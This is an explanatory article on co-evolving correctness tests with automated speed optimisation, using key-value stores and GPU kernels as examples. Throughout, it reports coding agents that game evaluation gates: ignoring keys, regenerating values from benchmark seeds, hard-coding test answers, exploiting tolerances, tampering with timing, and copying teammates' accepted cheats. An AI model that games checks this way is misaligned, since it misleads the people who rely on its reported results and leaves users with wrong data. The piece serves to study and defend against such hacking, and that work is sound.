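# Co-evolving correctness tests and performance optimisation in automated code synthesis

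## What does it mean for tests and performance optimisation to evolve together?

Automated code synthesis is the writing of programs by software, today usually by a large language model. A coding agent is a large language model that can run commands, read their output and edit files. Given a working program and a way to time it, an agent can rewrite the program hundreds of times and keep the fastest version. That version must still do the same job as the original. Tests are the main way to check this in practice. They run the new code on chosen inputs and compare its answers with the right ones. Tests and performance optimisation evolve together when the tests are changed during the search for speed, in response to the programs it produces.

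The search is a loop. An agent proposes a program, and the *correctness gate*, the set of tests a program must pass before its speed counts, accepts or rejects it. A timer then measures any program that got through, and the agent works from the result when it makes its next attempt. Every version of the program that comes up along the way is a *candidate*. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, a study of such searches from IBM Research, write the value of a run after t steps as

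M(t) = max f(x_s), for s from 1 to t,

where x_s is the candidate at step s and f is its score. In the simplest case f is the candidate's speed if it passes the gate and zero if it fails. Correctness enters the formula only through f, and f is whatever the *checker* computes, the checker being the whole evaluation program: the gate, the timing code and the scoring. *Autopoiesis* (2026), which sets out the usual stages of this kind of synthesis, treats automated evaluation as the critical safeguard against a model's mistakes. A great deal hangs on it, then.

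The running example here is a key-value store, a program that stores data under labels and returns it on request. The command put(k, v) stores the value v under the key k, and get(k) returns it. The basic rule is that reading a key returns the last value written to it. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, built their experiments on key-value stores partly because this rule is easy to check by comparing bytes. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) also keeps to easily checked problems, on the ground that tests are "only partial correctness specifications". Even with this easily checked rule, Liu and colleagues catalogued nine ways in which agents had inflated the results across four of their runs.

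The owner of the store begins with a *specification*, the written statement of what the program must do, on what hardware and for what workload. For a small store it might read: keys are whole numbers from 0 to 2^64 − 1; a get returns the last value put under its key, or "empty" if there is none; the store runs on one server and uses at most 8 GB of memory; half the requests are reads and half are writes. An *invariant* is a property that must hold in every run, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The last-value rule is an invariant that this specification states. Many owners would leave out another invariant, that the store should keep answering requests while it saves a backup, because any engineer would take it for granted.

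To write tests, the owner also needs the correct answers, which come from a *reference solution*, a trusted implementation that can be slow and simple. For a key-value store, this can be a list of every put in order, with each get searching from the end. The checker sends the same requests to the reference solution and the candidate and compares the replies.

### Three sets of programs

The programs that an agent could write for this task include those that pass the tests (set T), those that satisfy the written specification (set S), and those that do what the owner wants (set W). If the tests were complete and the specification left nothing out, the three sets would be identical, and the fastest program in T would be the one to deploy.

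A program can easily be in T but outside both S and W. Suppose the only test stores "red" under key 1 and then asks for key 1. A program that ignores keys and returns the most recently stored value will pass, and it will be very fast because it stores only one value. But if we store "red" under key 1 and then "blue" under key 2, a get on key 1 returns "blue" instead of "red".

Real checkers miss errors almost as crude as this one. One of the tasks that Oved and colleagues used asks for a program that orders 100 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The benchmark checks that the transactions in a schedule form a valid ordering, but not that all 100 are included. The best program from one search strategy scheduled only one transaction and scored 21,277, while the best program that scheduled all 100 scored 4,386. Such programs can also arise without a search for speed. *Auditing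 Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded bug-fixing attempts from a set used to train a coding model. In 19.4 per cent of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the trusted fix on a case described in the bug report, which places it in T but outside S.

The gap between S and W is harder to see, because no test derived from the specification will reveal it. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, point out that if a specification omits part of the intended behaviour, an agent can drop that part and still satisfy the specification. The backup example above is real. Every store that Liu and colleagues synthesised stops all writers while it saves a checkpoint, the copy from which it recovers after a crash. The stores met the specification's requirement for a certain consistency after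 recovery, but the specification didn't cover long pauses, which few owners of a live service would accept. In an earlier case, the specification gave a memory budget of 8 GB, and the agent sized its index to fill the whole budget, so the store ran out of memory within 30 seconds of evaluation. Adding a line about headroom to the specification fixed this, and the same agent then left roughly 15 per cent free.

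People working on automatic program repair encountered the gap between T and W before language models wrote much code. They call a patch "plausible" if it passes every test, and "correct" only if it does what the developers intended, as described in *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020). The same paper cites an earlier finding that the overwhelming majority of plausible patches from three repair tools were incorrect.

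A gate can pass a wrong program, one in T but outside W (*false acceptance*), or fail a correct one (*false rejection*). For example, if two clients write to key 7 at the same instant, either value may count as the last, so a test that allows only the second client's value will sometimes fail a correct store. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), who train language models with tests as the source of reward, call these errors false positives and false negatives. They note that both mistrain the model, by rewarding bad code or withholding reward from good code. In a search for speed, a false acceptance may lead the owner to deploy a broken store, while a false rejection may rule out the fastest correct design that the search was going to find.

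### Three rounds of a toy run

The following run and its figures are invented, but the shortcut in it copies one that Liu and colleagues found in practice. The gate has a single test, which stores a value under every key from 0 to 999, overwrites half of the values, reads them all back and compares the results with those of the reference solution.

In round one the agent writes an ordinary hash table. The program scrambles each key into a slot number and stores the key there next to its value. On a read it compares the stored key with the one requested, and if they differ it moves on to the next slot. The program passes the tests, and the timer records 2.0 million requests per second. The program is in T, S and W.

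In round two the agent submits something much shorter:

```
put(k, v):   slot[k mod 1024] = v
get(k):      return slot[k mod 1024]
```

The candidate does not scramble keys, store them or compare them. The 1,000 test keys all land in different slots, so every reply matches and the candidate passes. The timer records 3.1 million requests per second, and the loop keeps this program as its best. But key 1029 falls into the same slot as key 5. A customer who writes to key 1029 overwrites the value under key 5, and the next person to read key 5 gets the wrong customer's data. The tests miss this because they use no key above 999, although the specification allows any key up to 2^64 − 1.

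Before round three, the code goes to an *auditor*, an agent that inspects candidates for tricks of this kind and writes tests or guidance in response. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses the same word for a model that reads a candidate and must produce an input, and its expected output, on which the candidate fails. Here the auditor finds that get never looks at a stored key, and writes a test that puts "ann" under 5 and "bob" under 1029, then gets 5 and expects "ann". The reference solution returns "ann", so the test is sound. An agent could write special code for 5 and 1029, so the auditor makes the test draw new random keys from the full range in each run, using a source that the coding agent cannot see. The test becomes part of the gate. The round-two program now fails and is eliminated, so the agent has to look for speed elsewhere. It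 returns to the hash table and stores short values directly in the slots, which avoids a memory access on many reads. The new candidate passes both tests at 2.4 million requests per second.

So the best score on record has fallen from 3.1 to 2.4 million, while the best usable store has improved from 2.0 to 2.4 million. Something similar happened in the real run, where the agent had to put back a proper hash function to pass the test with scrambled keys. This reduced the measured speed by 17 per cent.

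Through round two, the gate was a *fixed test set*, which someone chose before the run and which would have stayed the same until the end. From round three, it was an *evolving test set*, meaning that an auditor or a person can add, revise or remove tests while the agent is still producing candidates.

Three rounds apply very little *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly the search selects for the score. Pressure rises with the number of candidates and with the feedback on each attempt. An agent that reads the text of a failed test has more information than one that learns only that its attempt failed. Liu and colleagues ran 50 iterations for each specification. Oved and colleagues allowed each strategy 8,000 proposals per task, in forty independent runs, and the schedule with one transaction appeared in two of those runs.

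The two lines of code from round two would have been legitimate if the specification had guaranteed that keys always run from 0 to 999. The array would then have been correct for every permitted input and faster than any hash table. This is *specialisation*, a legitimate speed-up that relies on a property the specification guarantees. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction. If densely packed whole-number keys are a real feature of the deployment, they say, the owner should write that into the specification, and indexing by the key itself then counts as specialisation. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a stricter evaluation of programs for graphics processors, follows a similar principle. Its tests vary the numbers in the input arrays but not the arrays' shapes, because tuning code to a known shape is normal good practice in that field.

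Under the specification as it stood, the round-two store is a case of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. This definition applies whether the agent noticed the tidy test keys and relied on them or just wrote a careless array, and the customer gets the wrong data either way. Other writers use the term more narrowly. The Qwen Team uses it for actively exploiting a leak, such as a finished fix that the agent found on the internet, and counts a wrong program that passes thin tests as an ordinary false positive. *Countdown-Code* (2026) looks for test values copied into the program or for canned answers, and cautions that passing the visible tests but failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking.

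Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, come close to the opposite view. They give an agent one set of tests to work with and keep back a second set of *held-out tests*, whose content and results the code-writing agent never sees. If s_val and s_test are the shares of each set that a program passes, they measure reward hacking by the gap

Δ = s_val − s_test,

and take a gap of zero to indicate that no hacking is happening. As a measure of how far T has drifted from S the gap is useful, since their held-out tests add no requirement that the specification lacks. The reading of zero seems too strong. Held-out tests are only another sample of what the specification requires, and a program may be wrong on inputs that neither set contains. For a search that rewards speed the broad sense of the term is the more practical one, because the owner has to get rid of the round-two store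 whatever the agent was up to.

### The thesis and its rivals

Liu and colleagues write, "Correctness validation and performance optimization must co-evolve." They argue that nobody can list the invariants in advance. The agent exploits whatever the tests do not forbid, and many missing invariants are discovered only after a candidate has exploited the gap. In their own system, Jitskit, an auditor adds tests during the run. They contrast this with an earlier project, Bespoke OLAP, which synthesises database engines and handles correctness and performance in separate phases. Their claim is a lesson drawn from failures in their own early runs, which involved only one kind of software.

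"Co-evolve" slightly overstates what happened in the toy run, where the programs competed with one another and most of them lost, while the tests accumulated. People also use the word for different timescales. The Qwen Team conclude that "verification must co-evolve with the generator", and their generator is the model itself, which changes over the course of training. Zhang and colleagues want evaluation frameworks to co-evolve with the capabilities of models, which in their case meant publishing a revised benchmark once newer models had learned to exploit the old one. The Berkeley version is faster, with tests that change inside a single run of under twelve hours.

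Some approaches leave the tests unchanged. One is to keep them fixed but hidden, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a hidden test suite as the usual source of reward in training and evaluating the models behind coding agents. Another is to judge the code directly. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a second model examines each submission that has passed the tests, and any that it classifies as a successful hack receives zero reward. A third is to require a proof of equivalence. Ye and colleagues require the agent to deliver, along with its faster program, a machine-checked proof that the program returns the same result as the old one on every input. Where the score rewards skipping a rare case that no test reaches, Liu and colleagues suspect that richer testing may not be enough, and that some form of verification or stronger invariant checking is likely to be necessary.

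## Why does optimising for speed make a fixed test suite less reliable?

A test suite can be good enough to check one program but still be a poor basis for choosing among two hundred. The search keeps only the fastest program that passes, and programs that skip part of the required work are often fast. The more candidates an agent tries, the more likely it is that one of these incomplete programs passes the tests and is selected, even though the tests haven't changed.

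### The risk in keeping the fastest

Suppose that a share q of the candidates that pass the gate are wrong and also faster than any correct program, and that all the others are correct. An agent produces n accepted candidates, each independent of the rest, and the owner keeps the fastest. That program is correct only if none of the n is a fast wrong one, which happens with probability (1 − q)^n. So

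P(the fastest is wrong) = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

The formula can also be solved for q. If the owner will accept a risk of r, q must be no larger than 1 − (1 − r)^(1/n).

| Accepted candidates (n) | Risk if q = 2% | Largest q that holds the risk at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.51% |
| 50 | 64% | 0.10% |
| 200 | 98% | 0.026% |

The right-hand column shows how much stricter checking must become as the search grows. The permitted q is roughly 0.05 divided by n, so if the number of candidates quadruples, the gate can let through only about a quarter of the former share of fast wrong programs. If the gate stays the same, the risk rises each time the run is extended.

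The model is only an illustration, and the 2 per cent is invented. Zhang and colleagues give a rough real figure for GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. They had two language models review 453 generated kernels that had passed both the ordinary and the hidden tests and had run faster than PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library. Both language models flagged six of the kernels, and a manual review found that four of those were hacks, or 0.9 per cent of the 453. With q at 0.9 per cent, the fastest of 50 candidates would be wrong 36 per cent of the time. This estimate is loose because the kernels came from many different problems, the two language models may have missed some hacks, and a hack that beats PyTorch need not beat every legitimate kernel.

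A simpler rule is to generate programs until one passes the tests and then stop. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) analysed this rule in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. On any one task, the chance that the returned program is wrong equals the share of wrong programs among those that pass, and further sampling cannot reduce it. When they added a penalty for each wrong program that got through, they found that the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if computing is free. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard ones, where a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

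Under their rule, the risk of ending up with a wrong program on a given task stays the same as more candidates are tried. Keeping the fastest program pushes that risk towards certainty. Stroebl and colleagues separate verification, which accepts or rejects each program on its own, from ranking, which picks the best of several. A search for speed does both, and the ranking raises the risk only if wrong programs tend to be faster than correct ones. If the two were equally fast, the winner would be wrong with probability q however many candidates there were. If wrong programs were usually slower, ranking by speed would favour correct ones.

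### Skipped work is faster work

Optimising for speed is likely to make a fixed test suite less reliable because most requirements on a program take time to meet. A key-value store has to compare keys, copy values and perhaps wait for the disk before it confirms a write. If no test covers one of these steps, the agent gains speed by dropping it, as it did with the key comparison in the toy run. An agent asked to improve the wording of the store's error messages might still break the store by accident, but doing so wouldn't raise its score.

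Zhang and colleagues report a clear example involving ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The benchmark's test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so ReLU had no effect on them. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returns the input untouched if its dimensions exactly match the test input's. The kernel passed and was timed at 374 times the speed of PyTorch, the highest speed-up in the benchmark. Each model had only five independent attempts per problem, so there was little selection and no feedback. Even so, on 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of the seven models produced a kernel that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. Of those 35, 26 were among the 100 problems that consist of a single operation, such as ReLU, where there is often a simple way to avoid the computation.

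Optimising for speed can favour inaccurate code even when the model is not trying to cheat. A program can compute a variance safely by going through the data once to find the mean and again to add up the squared deviations. A well-known shortcut subtracts the square of the mean from the mean of the squares, which needs only one pass but loses precision badly on some data. According to Zhang and colleagues, frontier models keep choosing the shortcut because it saves a pass over memory. One such kernel was accurate to within 0.0001 on the ordinary inputs but off by as much as 0.236 when the inputs were three times larger.

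Speed also has no upper limit. When the score is the share of tests passed, a program that cheats can at best tie with an honest one at 100 per cent, but a program that cheats on speed can beat every honest one by a factor of a thousand. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents try to speed up the server that runs a language model, and one submission reported 118 million tokens (word fragments) per second after tampering with the way speed was measured. The same run passed the benchmark's quality check with 122 correct answers out of 500, just above the threshold of 121.6. In *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a few agents reported speed-ups far above any that survived checking, and manual inspection showed that some of these agents had worked out how the validator exercised the program and fitted the code to that. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes implausibly large gains from kernels that only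 returned stored outputs. An auditor looking for wrong programs can therefore start at the top of the leaderboard.

### When candidates are not independent

In a real search the candidates inherit code from one another and the agent learns from its scores, so the assumption of independence fails. The formula can be repaired. Let q_i be the chance that candidate i is a fast wrong program, given that none of the earlier ones was. Then

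P(the fastest is wrong) = 1 − (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2)…(1 − q_n),

which holds with or without independence. What changes is that the q_i can move in either direction. Fifty small edits to one sound hash table explore less than fifty programs written from scratch, and their q_i may be close to zero, in which case the simple formula overstates the danger. The one-transaction schedule, for instance, turned up in only two of forty runs. But an agent that sees its scores may also learn where the gate is weak. If q_i is 2 per cent for the first ten candidates and 10 per cent for the next forty, the risk after fifty is 99 per cent instead of 64.

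The problem gets worse once the agent finds a fast wrong program. The best score M(t) cannot fall while the gate stays the same, and by assumption no correct program is fast enough to replace the wrong one. Only another wrong program can replace it, and the agent will probably write that program by editing the current one.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how strongly one candidate can shape the next. Teams of agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat that the tests had accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who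 saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat.

These figures come from one OpenAI model. In the same position, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The set-up is also harsher than a search for speed, where programs without hacks do pass and are only slower. But many searches show the agent its earlier candidates, so Vaid's result is a reason to remove a hack from that history as well as to write a test against it. Feedback about the tests needs similar care. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told which hidden inputs it failed on could adjust its output for those inputs without fixing the bug.

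### SpecBench

*SpecBench*, introduced earlier for its gap Δ between visible and held-out pass rates, is the broadest attempt to measure how far a visible test suite can overstate correctness. Its searches score programs by the share of tests passed, so the results do not capture the added effect of optimising for speed. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each visible test exercises one feature. For a database, the visible tests cover SELECT, JOIN and GROUP BY separately, while a held-out test might join two tables, group by a column from one of them and filter the result. The specification requires the database to support such combinations.

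Nearly every agent came close to a full score on the visible tests. The gaps varied widely, and Zhao and colleagues relate them to task size and model capability.

Zhao and colleagues compare task size with the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. This percentile rises by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (the abstract gives 28), though the fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of possible interactions between features, which grows much faster than the number of features. For example, ten features form 45 pairs, and fifty form 1,225.

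The benchmark's short tasks have 53 visible tests on average for 5,100 lines of reference code, and the long ones have 54 for 45,600 lines, so the number of tests per thousand lines falls from about ten to little more than one. Some of the slope may therefore come from programs growing while their test suites don't. An owner who keeps a fixed test set while an agent makes ambitious changes is in a similar situation.

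Weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and held-out test scores, but even the strongest models had some gap. Zhao and colleagues rank the models by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, which they admit is a coarse measure of capability. The visible scores were almost identical across models, and the differences appeared only in the held-out tests.

The most common pattern in these failures was a program whose features worked individually but failed in combination, such as a database that passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones. Deliberate exploits were rare, but one occurred when the agent was asked to write a C compiler. At one point it had a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the test programs and returned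 answers computed in advance with an existing compiler. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search kept the table because it selected programs only by their visible score.

A larger compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in 186,000 lines under continuous human supervision, is a milder case. It handled all of the more than 900 C programs in the standard collection that its developers used to check it. On SpecBench it passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the held-out ones. It compiled valid programs well but also accepted invalid ones, such as a program that declares the same variable twice, because the standard collection contains only valid programs. Some of the agents' own compilers had no gap between visible and held-out scores because they did not work at all, so a small gap is evidence of quality only if both scores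 are high.

Zhao and colleagues also added visible tests that combine features, leaving the held-out set unchanged. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points, and on several tasks it barely moved. They conclude that more tests help when the agent is able to do the work and lacks only the signal. This limits what an evolving test set can achieve, although their extra tests were all in place from the start, whereas an auditor who has read the failing program can write tests for the specific fault it contains.

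### Self-improving code agents

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), an earlier study by the same four researchers at the company Weco AI, does reward speed. In it, an agent optimises a public score that takes little compute, and the researchers check whether the gain carries over to a private score that is closer to real use. Zhao and colleagues reprint the study as an appendix to SpecBench, so its numbers are easy to mistake for SpecBench's.

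The experiments used two kinds of task. In 43 kernel tasks, the public score was the speed of the kernel in isolation, and the private score was the speed of training a complete model that used the kernel. In ten algorithm tasks, such as scheduling and packing, the public score came from a few test cases and the private score from the full set. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each had 100 steps per task and three independent trials. A run counted as a hack if the public score improved and the private one did not.

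By that standard, 73.8 per cent of the kernel runs and 46.8 per cent of the algorithm runs were hacks. Without any countermeasure, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest hack rate on kernels (84.0 per cent) and the lowest on algorithms (33.3 per cent). GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest on kernels (70.5 per cent) and the highest on algorithms (55.7 per cent).

On the kernel tasks, the reported percentage of reward hacking rose from 26.4 per cent at step 10 to 57.8 per cent at step 100, which is the result most relevant to the selection argument. The abstract describes the figure this way, but the body describes it as the difference between the public and private success rates, which is not quite the same thing. On either definition, the public score became a worse guide to correctness as the search went on.

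These percentages do not estimate q, however, because a correct kernel can still count as a hack if its speed-up disappears inside a larger program. If a kernel takes up 1 per cent of the training time, doubling its speed cuts the total by half a per cent, which ordinary variation in timing could hide. Some runs did contain real faults, such as kernels that work only for certain input shapes. The study does not establish how many of the other "hacks" were correct kernels of little practical use.

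The researchers also tested a countermeasure called *retrospection*. The agent reviews its own run, including the code changes and scores, and reports whether the search seems to be exploiting the benchmark. If it flags exploitation, the warning goes into the prompts for later steps. The table shows the share of runs that were hacks, averaged over the three models.

| When the agent reviewed its run | Kernel tasks | Algorithm tasks |
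|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

It is hard to think of a mechanism that would work at 15 per cent but fail at both 10 and 20. Reviewing after each new best score looks more sensible, but it cut the rate on kernels by 19 points and raised it on algorithms by 21. The algorithm results come from only ten problems, so some of the difference may be noise. Retrospection is also unlikely to help much because it doesn't change the score. Even if an agent recognises a trick, the search will still rank it first.

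### Longer searches, instructions and stronger models

Some evidence goes against the argument. In SpecBench, the typical gap stayed roughly flat under the search strategy that refines a single line of programs and keeps the best so far, but it rose late in the search under the other two strategies. The worst cases persisted throughout and often grew. Zhao and colleagues claim only that more search does not reliably remove the problem, which is all their data support.

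*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the same company, reports a more striking exception. One agent rewrote the code that steers another agent's search. It proposed 99 rewrites over eight days, and the system kept a rewrite only if the resulting agent did better on scores that this agent could not see. On kernel tasks that played no part in the selection, the share of hacks, in the earlier study's sense, fell from 55 per cent to 39 and then to 32. The share was 39 per cent for a version that people had engineered over two years. The sample is small (38 combinations of kernel and training program), and Srikanth and colleagues cannot tell which rewrites were responsible. One rewrite added a reminder to every prompt that the final score would come from hidden data. The result doesn't contradict the selection model, because each agent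 had the same budget for its own search, but it suggests that selecting on hidden scores can make agents hack less, whereas selecting on visible scores seems to make them hack more.

Instructions can reduce cheating, but only up to a point. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compared prompts that gave only the rules of a game, prompts that told the agent to follow them strictly, and prompts that explicitly forbade hacking. The hacking rate fell with each stricter prompt in all five models but never reached zero. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which plants opportunities to cheat in many kinds of work, found that a reminder such as "Don't cheat!" could reduce cheating substantially, though Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after a reminder to submit its own work. Such instructions also don't prevent honest mistakes like the one-pass variance.

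The evidence on whether stronger models cheat less is mixed. *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write kernels, reports that a small model often cheated by copying the reference solution instead of writing its own. It explains that when a task is too hard for a model, hacked kernels are likely to be the only ones that earn any reward. A larger model did better, but it still began optimising the trivial operations and leaving the computationally heavy ones in PyTorch. Together with the smaller gaps that Zhao and colleagues found, this suggests that more capable models have less need to cheat, but it doesn't settle whether they will cheat when they can. On matched tasks in CheatBench, older models cheated less than current ones, even when they had found the opportunity. Cheating rates among current models range from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7.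 GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing fix in the software tasks, but it cheated every time in several other categories.

In the model, halving q lets the owner try twice as many candidates at the same risk. If q fell in the same proportion as the drop from 55 to 32 per cent, the owner could try about 1.7 times as many. Going from 50 candidates to 200 at the same risk would require q to fall to a quarter of its value.

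## What do false speed-ups look like, and how do they differ from legitimate specialisation?

A false speed-up is a gain in measured speed that the owner would not get, or would not accept, in real use. Either the program leaves out work it should do, or the measurement is wrong. Liu and colleagues sort the nine cases from their key-value stores into four classes by where the agent found its advantage. The table gives one example of each.

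| Class | Example | Symptom | Missing invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification mismatch | The store tells keys apart by a 32-bit hash instead of the full 64-bit key | 0.06% wrong results in 250 million operations | Different keys are never confused |
| Overfitting to the workload | The store keeps a short seed per key and recomputes the value on each read | A sixfold jump in throughput | The store can return any bytes that a client writes |
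| Exploiting the measuring apparatus | The new store's test driver cuts values off at 64 KB, the baseline's at 4 KB | A false gain of 85% | Both systems handle the same data |
| Changing state outside the system | A script reserves 12,000 large memory pages and never releases them | 24 GB missing across the whole machine | The machine is in the same state after a run as before it |

Six of the nine cases are specification mismatches or overfitting, which leave the owner with a store that can return wrong data. In the other three, the store may be sound, and the fault lies in the comparison or in what the run did to the machine. The unequal value limits are slightly puzzling because larger values should have slowed the new store down. The 85 per cent figure presumably came from counting bytes rather than requests.

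The right test depends on the class of false speed-up. The store with the short hash makes mistakes on the benchmark's own data, so a longer run of the same workload can expose it. An overfitted store may answer every benchmark request correctly no matter how long the run, in which case only different data will expose it. Detecting apparatus exploits requires checking the clock and the test driver. For example, in one comparison run without an auditor, the agent delayed updating the store's index until the validation phase, which the benchmark did not time.

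### The store that recomputed its values

Value regeneration, the seed trick in the table, came from a run on YCSB, a standard benchmark for key-value stores. The run had made no progress for about 12 iterations when throughput rose about sixfold. This surprised a reviewer, who read the code and found a pseudo-random number generator in the part that handles reads. YCSB generates each value from the key and a small seed. The agent had noticed this and written a program that stored only 16 bytes per key and regenerated the value on each read.

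The workload in Liu and colleagues' example specification has 250 million keys, 100-byte values and a memory budget of 8 GB. The values take up 25 GB, so a store that keeps them in full must hold most of them on disk. A store that keeps only 16 bytes per key needs 4 GB for them, which fits in memory.

Let G be the generator, k the key and s the seed. The benchmark writes v = G(k, s) and later checks that get(k) = v. The tests passed because the store computes G(k, s) itself and returns the result, which matches v byte for byte. Testing more keys would not expose this, because every value the benchmark can write comes from G. The comparison is sound, but the test data lack values that the store cannot compute itself.

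To fix this, the checker draws fresh random bytes r in each run, hidden from the agent, and writes v = G(k, s, r). No code written beforehand can predict r, so the store has to keep something that the client sent. However, it only has to keep the random part. If 16 bytes of a 100-byte value are random and the generator supplies the other 84, a store can keep the 16 and recompute the rest. If r stays the same for the whole run, a store could even save it from the first write and reuse it. Filling every value with fresh random bytes would prevent both shortcuts, but random data cannot be compressed, so the test would miss a legitimate gain from compression if the owner's real data compress well.

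Liu and colleagues put a random tag into the generator for each run and added a rule for the auditor that a read must not call a random number generator or hash the key. They presumably mean hashing the key to produce the value, since even an ordinary hash table hashes the key on every read to find the right slot. They also recommend tests that restart the store or put it under memory pressure. The trick also appeared in another run, where plain Claude Code, working without an auditor on a trace of photo requests from Tencent, stored a short prefix per key and recomputed the value on each read.

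### From a 37-fold gain to a 2 per cent one

Another store went further and kept only one bit per key, in a 25 MB bitmap. The bit could record that a key existed, and the read function made up a value. The store answered 176.6 million requests per second, a 37-fold gain, without storing any values. One bit cannot record which of two values a client wrote last, so the store could not have obeyed the last-value rule when the values differed. Liu and colleagues fixed the gate by adding a checksum over the complete value of every key, which suggests that the earlier check had compared less than that. They list the bitmap among the hacks that code audits missed and that only the correctness gate or a human reviewer caught.

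The truncated hash is harder to catch by testing because small tests almost never trigger it. A 32-bit hash has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the hash spreads keys evenly, a test with 1,000 keys has roughly 500,000 pairs of keys, and the chance that any pair shares a hash is about 1 in 8,600. With a million keys one would expect about 116 such pairs. When two keys do clash, the store treats them as one, and a client can read another key's data. Liu and colleagues therefore extended the evaluation to about a billion operations, as well as checking complete values. (They found two other rare faults, both involving writes that collide with other work in progress, in the run on Meta's Cachelib trace that the next section describes.)

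Liu and colleagues' new store showed a 2.1 per cent gain over the baseline that came from the state of the machine. Linux can merge small pages of memory into much larger ones while a program runs, which speeds up access. The three paired runs all took place within one warm-up period, in which the system had merged the new store's pages but not the baseline's. The gain disappeared with six or more paired runs across independent warm-up states. The independence matters more than the number of runs, because more runs in the same warm-up period would have repeated the same bias.

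Most readers would check the code before believing a 37-fold gain, but a gain of 2 per cent looks like ordinary progress. In the same paper's test of Jitskit's parts, the planner alone gave a 10.3 per cent improvement, and the planner and critic together gave 10.8 per cent. A warm-up effect of 2.1 per cent would be large enough to hide that difference of 0.5 percentage points.

### GPU kernels that pass without the right answer

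A test for a GPU kernel usually cannot demand identical bytes, because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the last digits. It allows a tolerance instead. KernelBench, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues made stricter, accepts an output ŷ in place of the correct y if every element satisfies

|ŷ − y| ≤ a + r|y|,

where a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one. At 16-bit precision both are 0.01. If a kernel returns zero, the left-hand side is simply |y|, and the kernel passes whenever the right answer is smaller than about 0.01.

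Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that an all-zero output passes on 4 of the 60 problems they examined. One is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Each row here has 393,216 entries, so a typical share is about 0.0000025, four thousand times smaller than the test's tolerance.

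Two kernels in Agarwal and colleagues' own results had benefited from this. One applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 entries instead of whole rows. Its rows added up to 384 instead of 1, but the individual values were only about 0.001, and for two days the team believed its speed-up of 1.741 was their best result. The other wrote only 0.3 per cent of its output and recorded a speed-up of 283. They investigated it because no kernel could move the required amount of data that fast. Both kernels arose without any optimisation pressure.

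Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing this check with one that requires the error relative to the size of the whole output, ‖ŷ − y‖/‖y‖, to be below 0.02. An output of zeros scores 1, so it fails by a factor of 50 however small the correct values are. They also propose checking how much of the output the kernel has written and whether known properties hold, such as softmax rows adding up to 1. They say any one of these checks would have caught both kernels, but checking the amount written would seemingly have missed the blockwise softmax, which filled its whole output. It is also easy to write a problem whose correct outputs are too small for the tolerance. In one of the 12 new problems they wrote, the largest correct output was at first only 1.25 times the tolerance.

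The ReLU kernel described earlier, which returns its input unchanged, is a hard-coded bypass that exploits the range of the inputs instead of the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues test for such bypasses by running each kernel on the standard inputs and again after multiplying them by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Negative inputs expose the most failures, but one kernel by Kimi K2.6, which was 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch, passed all four versions even though it paired about a billion predictions with the wrong targets. The task was to return the average error, and with random data the average hardly changes if the pairing is wrong. To catch this kernel, a test would need inputs for which the average depends on the pairing.

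*Kevin* reported an earlier weakness, a reused output buffer, in July 2025. If the candidate kernel receives the memory that held the reference solution's answer, and that memory hasn't been cleared, the kernel can compute nothing, return that answer and pass. Overwriting the memory with junk before the candidate runs prevents this.

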